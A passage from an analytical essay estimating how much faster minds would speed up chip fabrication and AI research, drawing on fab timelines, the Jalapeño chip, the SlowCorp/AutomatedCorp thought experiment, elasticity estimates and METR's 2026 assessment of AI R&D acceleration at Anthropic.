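| Raising the yield | 165 | 200 (4 rounds of test wafers) |
| First production lots | 0 | 155 |

The seventy days for refitting come from the roadmap, which listed twelve weeks for a change of generation in 2007, with a target of nine. A new process also needs new designs, but engineers can work on those while others finish the process. If a new plant is built instead, the seventy days become 654, the average length of a Taiwanese project.

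Most of the uncertainty is in process research. Five years is a plausible length for it, given that TSMC is already developing later generations whenever one enters production, but the figure of twenty successive rounds is a guess.

In the totals below, only thinking time shrinks as s rises. Computing time stays the same because the engineers' simulations run on today's computers. The table also lists the longest stage in each case.

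| Project | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New design | 3.2 years (circuit design) | 1.7 years (wafer processing) | 1.5 years (wafer processing) | 1.5 years (wafer processing) |
| New process | 6.6 years (process research) | 4.2 years (process research) | 3.9 years (process research) | 3.9 years (process research) |
| New process and plant | 8.2 years (process research) | 5.8 years (process research) | 5.5 years (process research) | 5.5 years (process research) |

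A tenfold speed-up saves almost as much time as any larger one. Raising it from ten to a thousand saves another two or three months, and raising it from a thousand to a million saves less than a day. Process research is the longest stage of developing a new process at every speed-up, but from s = 10 onwards more than nine tenths of that stage is spent waiting for test wafers.

The thinking share, p, is 52 percent for a new design, 41 percent for a new process and 33 percent for a new process that needs a new plant. Even infinitely fast engineers would therefore speed up a new design by a factor of only 2.1 and a new process by 1.7. The minimum time for a new process is 3.9 years with twenty rounds of process research. With the same amount of thinking, it falls to 2.5 years with ten rounds and rises to 5.3 years with thirty.

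Companies develop several processes at once, so the time between new processes is shorter than these totals. If companies kept the same overlap, a new process would arrive about every 1.8 years instead of every three.

At s = 1,000, a team designing a new chip would do 600 subjective days of work and wait more than 1,500 subjective years.

### A chip that AI helped design

The best-documented recent case of AI-assisted chip design is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that its own models sped up parts of the work. If a project like this normally takes one and a half to two years, the team saved nine to fifteen months.

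The saving is smaller if development is counted from an earlier date. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, and Peddie, in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, both count about sixteen months from the team's first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, which is only two to eight months faster than usual. In a chip-conference presentation that ServeTheHome (2026) covered live, OpenAI dated the first architectural concept to late 2024, between the other two starting points.

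AI was also only one reason for the speed. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses a lot of its circuitry from one custom chip to the next. Shan and colleagues credit AI, a large budget, a strong team and practical design choices. The only AI contributions they quantify are reductions of 8 and 10 percent in the area of two kinds of circuit. Those reductions make a better chip, but they don't show how many months AI saved.

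After tape-out, the project moved at roughly the usual pace. Shan and colleagues write that by late August 2026 the team had been working with real chips for only three months. The chips must therefore have arrived about six months after tape-out, compared with the five and a half months estimated above for an ordinary prototype. According to OpenAI's timeline, its Codex coding model was running on the chip in early 2026, which would have required an expedited lot. Chip plants could already meet either schedule without AI.

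Work sped up again once the chips were in the laboratory. OpenAI's models wrote much of the low-level software that runs language models on the chip, and the chip's throughput more than doubled in some tests within two weeks. In OpenAI's measurements, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the comparison systems.

But a corrected version was still in the plant in August. OpenAI had announced a first deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the chips coming at the end of the year. By the schedule in the table, the first production chips would come in July 2027, twenty months after tape-out. So even if AI alone cut the design stage from eighteen months to nine, it made the whole project only about 1.3 times faster.

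A smaller project shows how far design time might fall. The start-up Verkor.io gave its AI agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor and got back a layout twelve hours later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. Commercial chips, which are far more complicated, take 18 to 36 months to design. The 510 days of thinking in the table would coincidentally also take twelve hours at s = 1,000. Verkor produced only a layout, and a plant would need as long to manufacture it as any other design with the same number of layers.

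### Reducing the wait

So far, the fast engineers have followed today's schedule. They could also reorganise the work to spend less time waiting.

The engineers might need fewer rounds of testing if they ran more test wafers at once. Suppose a new process takes 24 rounds, each comparing ten settings with one wafer per setting, for a total of 240 wafers. Combining the rounds in pairs and testing all hundred combinations each time would take twelve rounds and 1,200 wafers. Combining them in fours would take six rounds and 60,000 wafers, more than half a month's output from one of the world's largest plants. The engineers would also have to know in advance what to test, as in drug screening. Halving the number of rounds seems realistic.

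Designers could make several versions of a chip at once and hope that one needs no correction. That would save them a second round of prototyping, but each version needs its own set of masks.

Expediting helps more. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Factory Integration* (2011) treats the super-hot lot as the fastest a production line can go. Such a lot has about five wafers, and the plant reserves machines ahead of it so it never queues. At 0.3 days per layer, 100 layers take 30 days instead of 125. This works only for a few lots, because the reserved machines stand idle while other lots wait. EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, explains that a plant could speed up all its wafers if it accepted a lower output. A civilisation of fast engineers might well pay for entire plants to run at half capacity for this reason.

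To go below 30 days, the plant would have to change how it handles wafers. In a lot of 25, each wafer waits at many machines while the other 24 are processed. The fastest lithography machines need only about twelve seconds per wafer, as industry forum user jms_embedded calculates. A single wafer going through a thousand steps at ten minutes each would be finished in about a week. But some steps take hours because a film has to grow or a material has to heat through, and moving wafers one by one requires very precise scheduling. Even halving the time wafers spend in the plant has proved hard. In 2011 the industry's roadmap set a goal of starting to do so by 2014, and IRDS's *Factory Integration* (2023), from the successor to that roadmap, still lists the same goal.

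Simulation could replace some tests. It already works well for circuits. OpenAI's simulator, for example, predicted Jalapeño's performance to within 5 percent of the later measurement. With a thousand subjective years to check a design, the engineers might not need to make a corrected version of the chip. A manufacturing process is harder to simulate, because many defects come from impurities and from interactions between steps that nobody has modelled. Suppose simulation replaces a third of the rounds.

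Finally, the engineers could look for recipes with fewer steps. TSMC already sells simplified versions of its 3- and 4-nanometre processes. But smaller transistors and denser wiring have roughly doubled the number of layers since the 28-nanometre generation, so a large cut would probably give up some of the improvement. The table is based on a fifth fewer layers.

| Change | Minimum for a new design, days | Minimum for a new process, days |
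|---|---|---|
| Today's schedule | 555 | 1,425 |
| More tests in parallel | 385 | 825 |
| Super-hot lots | 270 | 850 |
| More simulation | 385 | 1,025 |
| A fifth fewer layers | 480 | 1,160 |
| All four | 183 | 316 |

With all four changes, a new design takes six months instead of today's 3.2 years, and a new process takes ten and a half months instead of 6.6 years. These are about six and eight times faster, respectively, so reorganising the work would save more than raising s from ten to a million. If companies still overlapped their projects as they do now, existing plants would get a new process about every five months.

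Packaging and testing would now be the longest stage for a new design, at sixty days in total, because expediting shortens only the work on the wafers. Test wafers would still take most of the time for a new process.

A process that also needs a new plant would still take two and a half years (900 days), nearly three quarters of it for construction. Today a company can save time by starting construction while its engineers are still developing the process. If the engineers finished in six months, the building would be far from ready, and the project would take about two years even if construction began on the first day. Starting that early would also require the builders to know what the process needed before anyone had developed it.

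More construction crews wouldn't necessarily finish a plant sooner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC built or converted nine sections of its plants a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. Building more sections a year adds capacity sooner, but it doesn't make any one section finish earlier. Even if every country built as quickly as Japan, the average project would take only about three months less.

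## Three imaginary AI companies with slow, normal and fast researchers

Faster researchers would not have to wait for wafers or a new chip plant to improve algorithms, but they would still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments, especially when testing new ways to train AI models. If the researchers sped up and the chips didn't, each researcher would have much less computing power per subjective year.

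AI companies supply most of the evidence on how much this would matter, because they spend heavily on both researchers and chips. The people who study these companies mostly want to know what happens when AI systems take over the research. Like those systems, uploads would bring a great deal of thought to a limited number of chips.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) begins with researchers who are slower than today's. It describes three companies that use the same total amount of computing but differ in time, staff and talent.

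| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | all at the median of a leading AI company | today's mix, after rapid hiring | all at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
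| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future. The times are subjective. In calendar time, each company works for a year with 10 million chips, and their researchers think at roughly 1/50, 1 and 50 times normal human speed. People who think 50 times faster would experience a year with 10 million chips as fifty years with 200,000 chips. AutomatedCorp's researchers are AI systems, and working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in their speed. Running them would take about a fifth of the company's chips.

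Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, asks how long NormalCorp would need to match SlowCorp's week of progress. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody of above-median talent, so he guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year, which would make it at least ten times as fast. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp also multiplies the time by 50, but it multiplies the staff by 50 instead of 5 and makes everyone world-class. It should therefore help at least as much, and his best guess is a factor of about 20.

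Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, make the same argument in one sentence of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if researchers worked at a tenth of the speed.

Greenblatt gave AutomatedCorp a larger change in staff because each extra person adds less. A fivefold change with a duplication exponent (λ) of 0.7 and a fiftyfold change with an exponent of 0.3 both alter effective labour about threefold. One reader thought a factor of 10 was more likely than a factor of 20, because a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times each. Greenblatt replied that most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. At λ = 0.4, which he considers harsh, 50 times as many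 workers count for only five times as much labour.

Under these guesses, each step between companies changes effective labour about 160-fold and progress 10- to 20-fold. If the same relationship held up to a thousandfold speed-up (s = 1,000), researchers would make progress roughly 20 to 60 times faster. That is probably too high, because it also attributes the benefit of better researchers to speed.

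### Why slowing down may hurt more than speeding up helps

Greenblatt supports the symmetry by imagining aliens who have as many chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly. They would wonder what researchers at human speed could achieve, just as we wonder about AutomatedCorp. He argues that we should expect similar gains from both speedups unless the benefits of faster thinking happen to run out at human speed.

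He also gives the best example of how the symmetry could fail. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would harvest very little, but a hundred times more water wouldn't help much. An AI company that has balanced its spending on salaries and chips may likewise lose a lot if its researchers slow down but gain little if they speed up.

Amdahl's law shows that slowing researchers' thinking can change how long research takes much more than speeding it up. If thinking takes up a share p of research time, researchers who think 50 times slower take (1 − p) + 50p times as long as normal researchers, and those who think 50 times faster take (1 − p) + p/50 times as long.

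| Thinking share p | Slowdown with researchers 50 times slower | Speed-up with researchers 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 8.5 |
| 0.97 | 49 | 20 |

Someone could therefore agree that slow researchers would make a company ten times slower and still expect fast ones to barely speed it up. Faster researchers alone would speed up a project by a factor of 20 only if thinking took up 97 percent of its time.

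The alien example doesn't save the argument if anyone can measure p. In the table's top row, thinking takes 18 percent of our time but 92 percent of the aliens' time, so we could tell which of the two we were by surveying how researchers spend their working hours. Greenblatt accepts that experiments could show such a difference, but he doubts that anyone can reliably work it out from theory.

He answers the wheat example with history. In 2025, AI researchers used more than ten million times as much computing power as they had in 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program, set off the current boom. He argues that if research needed a narrow balance between people and chips, such a large change would have upset it. This is decent evidence that extra chips remain useful when the number of people grows much more slowly. It is weaker evidence that abundant extra thought would be useful if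 the chips stayed the same.

### Unfamiliar ratios and long training runs

Some readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubted that they could imagine SlowCorp at all. One asked what a researcher would do with 625,000 chips. The industry adapted its methods gradually as computing power grew, so a company that suddenly had 250 times as many chips per person would struggle. In a world that had always had few researchers and many chips, SlowCorp would have developed different methods. It would have spread training runs over far more chips, so that they finished in a day, and automated much of the search for good settings. The reader expected it to progress more slowly than today's companies but had no idea by how much.

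Part of this objection does not apply to the aliens, because they have had their whole history to adapt. AutomatedCorp would also start out badly adapted, with one chip per researcher, but its staff would have fifty years to change their methods. Greenblatt concedes that getting by with a week instead of a year is probably harder on people than getting by with a year instead of fifty. He suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead of one to compensate.

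Another reader objected that the value of a chip-year depends on how a company spreads it over time. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so ten times as many chips don't finish the job ten times sooner. Greenblatt had asked readers to ignore this. Under a literal reading of his table, AutomatedCorp can train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. In calendar time that means about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which works only if the training divides well among them. Greenblatt proposed picturing SlowCorp with 10 million chips that each run 50 times faster. The reader accepted the correction but couldn't set aside the original intuition. Some of SlowCorp's apparent weakness may therefore come from its chips rather than its slow staff.

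Long training runs would also hold back AutomatedCorp. Chan and colleagues note that a leading model can take three months or more to train. Three months is over twelve subjective years at s = 50 and 250 at s = 1,000.

The researchers could shorten the wait by training smaller models, or by improving existing ones without retraining them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests using part of every efficiency gain to save time. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could make its runs three times shorter and still put ten times as much effective computing into each model. Companies have had little reason to do this because a rival's progress in three months rarely makes a new model obsolete, but it might if progress were twenty times faster than today.

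### Whether small experiments predict large ones

AutomatedCorp could run a great many experiments if it kept them small. The most important disagreement about sped-up AI research is probably over how much the company would learn from them.

One reader argued that the scarce resource is experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than computing power in general. The largest models have grown too, so these experiments have not become ten million times more plentiful since AlexNet, and Greenblatt's history doesn't test this version of the bottleneck. The reader asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Models that small may be unable to learn such skills, in which case the experiments would have shown nothing.

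Greenblatt answered that many methods invented on smaller models still work in much larger ones. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is an example. If only experiments near the largest scale were useful, most past research would be useless for bigger future models.

He also proposed that a company with fast researchers could train its main models with 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of the most it could use, and run many experiments close to that size. By his estimate, this would set it back a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times the normal pace, it would make that up in about ten weeks. The reader who had raised the objection found this plausible.

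Before OpenAI trained GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought takes this as a sign that researchers could often skip large experiments. But OpenAI was predicting how a training method it had already chosen would perform at a larger size. Choosing between methods is harder, because some changes that improve small models have no effect on large ones or make them worse. Another reader guessed that developers usually test a new training method on a model at least a hundredth the size of the final one before adopting it.

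*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a study led by Hans Gundlach that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Between 2012 and 2023, the innovations in the study made training 6,930 times more efficient at the largest scale. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 that is the same at every size. The transformer is again an example of a scale-dependent innovation, since its gains are small in small models but large in large ones.

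Someone who had tested these innovations only on small models would have missed most of their value. A researcher who tested each one at several small sizes might have noticed that its benefit grew with model size, and fast minds would have plenty of time for that kind of analysis. This analysis would not help with skills that appear only in large models.

### A thousand times more thought on the same chips

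The earlier formula for thought and experiments, with its constant elasticity σ, also describes this trade-off. Its inputs here are research labour and experimental compute (the computing power spent on testing ideas), each weighted by importance, and its output is the effective research effort that enters the growth law. At σ = 1, dividing labour by 50 reduces effective effort by the same factor that multiplying labour by 50 increases it. Greenblatt's symmetry is therefore a claim that σ is close to 1. If σ is below 1, slowing researchers down reduces effective effort by a larger factor than speeding them up increases it, and the reverse is true if σ is above 1.

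The table shows how much effort rises if labour increases a thousandfold and experimental compute stays fixed.

| σ | Equal weights | Labour with a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 330 | 174 |

If a company spends its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the research budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. The right-hand column shows this case.

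In these figures, a thousandfold speed-up counts as a thousand times more labour. This leaves out the advantage fast researchers have when each step depends on the last. It also leaves out the time experiments take. Ten three-month training runs in a row take two and a half years, however fast the researchers think.

### Measuring σ at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer σ from what AI companies buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily a company can replace people with chips, the more computing per researcher it should buy in response. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with σ = 2.58 will use six times as much computing per researcher, one with σ = 0.5 will use 1.4 times as much, and one with σ = 0 won't change the ratio.

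Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu analysed them in two ways:

- Counting all research computing as the input gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labour and computing are then strong substitutes.
- Counting experiments at the scale of the largest models gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

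The estimates diverge because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards computing, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a single experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies shifted their spending towards experiments anyway, as they would if labour couldn't replace them.

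With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in thought raises research effort 330-fold under the first estimate and not at all under the second. We can't tell from the data which estimate is right, because that depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones.

The data are also weak. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales or operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu estimated spending on research computing from a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They say this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

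Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for the same company and year, with 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the result if it were the same factor every year, since the calculation depends only on changes. But if companies have gradually shifted towards experiments, both estimates could be wrong.

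The higher estimate also depends on the method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. At 0.89, labour and computing are weak complements, and a thousandfold increase in thought raises effort 16-fold instead of 330-fold. The frontier estimate stays near or below zero in every variant.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so AI agents could supply the labour instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

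### Faster progress on a fixed number of chips

If the researchers are software, better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each one needs. The same chips can then run more researchers, or run them faster, so they find the next improvement sooner. Progress might accelerate even without more chips.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same hardware holds two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the total time converges to eight months as the pattern continues. If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays constant.

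The return to research, r, determines which of these outcomes occurs. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, and it equals λ/β in the growth law. The fizzling example has r = 0.63 and the explosive one has r = 1.7. Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, meaning λ > β. The same condition applied to uploads who used better chips to run more copies of themselves.

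Whitfill and Wu show that this condition is sufficient only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps effort, however many researchers the chips can hold. Progress can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that every advance makes the next one easier. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant team of humans would then have produced an explosion too. Effort might still grow a lot before reaching the cap, by about 325-fold with equal weights and σ = 0.89.

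Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought cites central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Efficiency figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as entirely new abilities, so Forethought's overall guess is between 1 and 4.

All of these fields had access to increasing computing power, which may explain part of their progress. Forethought therefore lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips. At r = 0.7, a doubling time that started at one month would lengthen by 35 percent with each doubling. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

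Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of r, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. The average λ behind this calculation is 1.40, which would mean doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Duplicated work should push λ below 1, so the data probably don't separate λ from β very well. Chan and colleagues also share Trammell's doubt that such models hold for very large amounts of research labour, since economists have tested them only on growth of a few percent a year.

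Forethought is also optimistic about experiments because, if a better algorithm lets a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop can experiment at that level. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, this doesn't help, because the same algorithm also makes the largest models more powerful, and researchers then need to experiment at that higher level. Both can be right, because experiments that need less compute help a company that is trying to reach a fixed level of ability, but not one that uses every gain to build the most powerful model it can.

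### Two conditions instead of one

A single measure of research labour implies that quantity can always make up for quality. Enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing.

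In his model, progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing for its own tasks, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to handle more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

Tadepalli averages four estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves and finds that the computing needed to reach the same performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second, with both measured in doublings, gives a return of 1.07, barely above the required 1.

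He measures capability by the length of tasks that AI models succeed at half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled humans. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the mix of short and long tasks in a standard test suite that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra computing, he gets a return of 3.45.

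Both central estimates pass, but their 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

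Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and it is also the input sources disagree on most. The lowest of his four estimates is the 2.6-fold gain over eleven years that doesn't depend on a model's size. If that were the right measure, the return would be only about 0.1.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate that each one-point gain on an index of model capabilities currently speeds up AI research by 9 percent. Self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 percent per point, though they add that the effect has been growing.

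Tadepalli's model uses computing power only to run the researchers. Experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, "appears nowhere in the model". His 49 percent therefore applies only if experiments never hold the researchers back. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is closer to the truth, meeting both of his conditions would not be enough.

From the first day, uploads could do every research task that humans do, so the capability condition would no longer matter. The efficiency condition would still matter, but it would apply to the computation needed to run a brain emulation, and most of what AI companies learn about training language models would not reduce that. Unless programmers found ways to run the same mind with fewer operations, sped-up uploads could keep improving AI without becoming faster or more numerous themselves.

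## What happened when AI sped up research work in 2025 and 2026

No upload exists, but AI has greatly sped up parts of research and programming since 2025, which partly tests these models. An upload at s = 10 would do everything ten times faster, including reading, arguing with colleagues and choosing what to try next. An AI agent may write in minutes a program that would have taken an engineer a day, but the engineer still decides what the program should do and reviews the result at ordinary speed.

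The gains from AI could therefore be smaller than those from uploads. They could also be larger in some respects, because AI agents work in many copies and know things their users don't, advantages that a person who merely thought faster would not have.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a whole AI company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

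METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR called it highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give factors between 1.1 and 2.9. Counting models from all developers gives a factor of 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for this lower figure: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

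METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make major contributions to the most important parts of model training, so people still led that work.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which we would need to know to predict what happens at higher speeds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't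 check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The estimate was higher than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who devised AutomatedCorp, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR, which also read the private version of that statement, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

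### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's figures for code are much larger. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the amount of code each engineer added per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and was eight times as high by the second quarter of 2026. In an October securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Anthropic reported that the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

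Amdahl's law offers a simple way to reconcile 45 times as much code with progress that is only twice as fast. Suppose coding used to take up a share p of research time and is now 45 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

1 / ((1 − p) + p/45) = 2

gives p = 0.51. If the overall factor were 1.3, p would be 0.24, and if it were 3, p would be 0.68. With p = 0.51, even instant coding would speed up research only 2.05 times. The increase from eight times as much code to 45 would have raised the overall factor from 1.8 to 2.

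Here p covers only coding. Uploads would also plan, read and discuss faster, so p and the maximum overall speedup would both be higher for them.

The calculation also treats 45 as the speedup in coding, but Anthropic measured the amount of code. Suppose an engineer spends half the day coding and the other half deciding what to build and checking it, and each line always needs the same amount of deciding and checking. If coding took no time, the engineer could write only twice as much code, because deciding and checking would fill the whole day. To write 45 times as much, the engineer would have to produce at least 22 times as much code per hour of deciding and checking.

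Some of that extra code is useful. Engineers can now build a tool for a single experiment or test an idea that wouldn't have justified a week's work. But AI also makes it easy to write code of little value, which is why Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 percent of their code.

Kwa (2026) reaches a higher figure from the earlier eightfold increase. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader of Kwa's note, however, described a team that could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

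Timing people directly would avoid the problem of counting code, but this has also become difficult. When METR (2026) compared developers' work with and without AI, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed tasks where AI probably helped most, and METR considers its result a likely lower bound.

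### Where programmers lost the gain

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how far AI's gains in writing code carried through to releasing software. They combined records of when more than 100,000 developers used AI with data on those developers from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't.

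Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. Agents that work alongside a programmer brought the cumulative gain to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. The gains were smaller at each later stage of software development. The table combines figures from LeadDev and MIT Sloan, which give slightly different numbers for releases.

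| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a shared program) | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20 to 30% |

These developers increased their code output about eightfold, as Anthropic's engineers did in the second quarter of 2026, but released at most 1.3 times as much software. The comparison is loose because research code doesn't need a public release, but it shows that an eightfold increase in code doesn't guarantee a similar increase in finished work.

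Demirer and colleagues blame the human work between writing a program and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, well below the 0.5 that corresponds to Amdahl's law. In the earlier formula for thought and experiments, with coding given a weight of 57 percent, 2.8 times as much coding then produces 1.3 times as many releases. A thousand times as much coding would produce only 1.33 times as many. (The weight is chosen to match the observed 30 percent, so the match isn't evidence for the formula.)

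A software company tried to overcome the same bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Completed pull requests per engineer did double, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

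The company overcame the limits of human review partly by letting automated tools check more of the code. This makes the reversal rate a weaker measure of quality, because developers can reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault. The target also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. Even so, the result suggests that the human bottleneck moves when a company reorganises its work.

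For uploads, most of this bottleneck would disappear, because a reviewer at s = 1,000 reads a thousand times faster. The losses between writing and releasing code are therefore weak evidence of what a team would lose if everyone in it were sped up. Another loss would remain, because faster programmers don't give their customers more time to use apps. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

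### How much faster the researchers became

METR's factor of two refers to the pace of model improvement, which depends only partly on researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up about tenfold to double that pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies spend more computing power on training and because better algorithms get more out of that power. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must have supplied the whole acceleration. Let f be the fraction of earlier progress that came from algorithms. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress had to speed up by a factor of

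1 + 1/f

At f = 0.5 that is 3, and at f = 0.8 it is 2.25.

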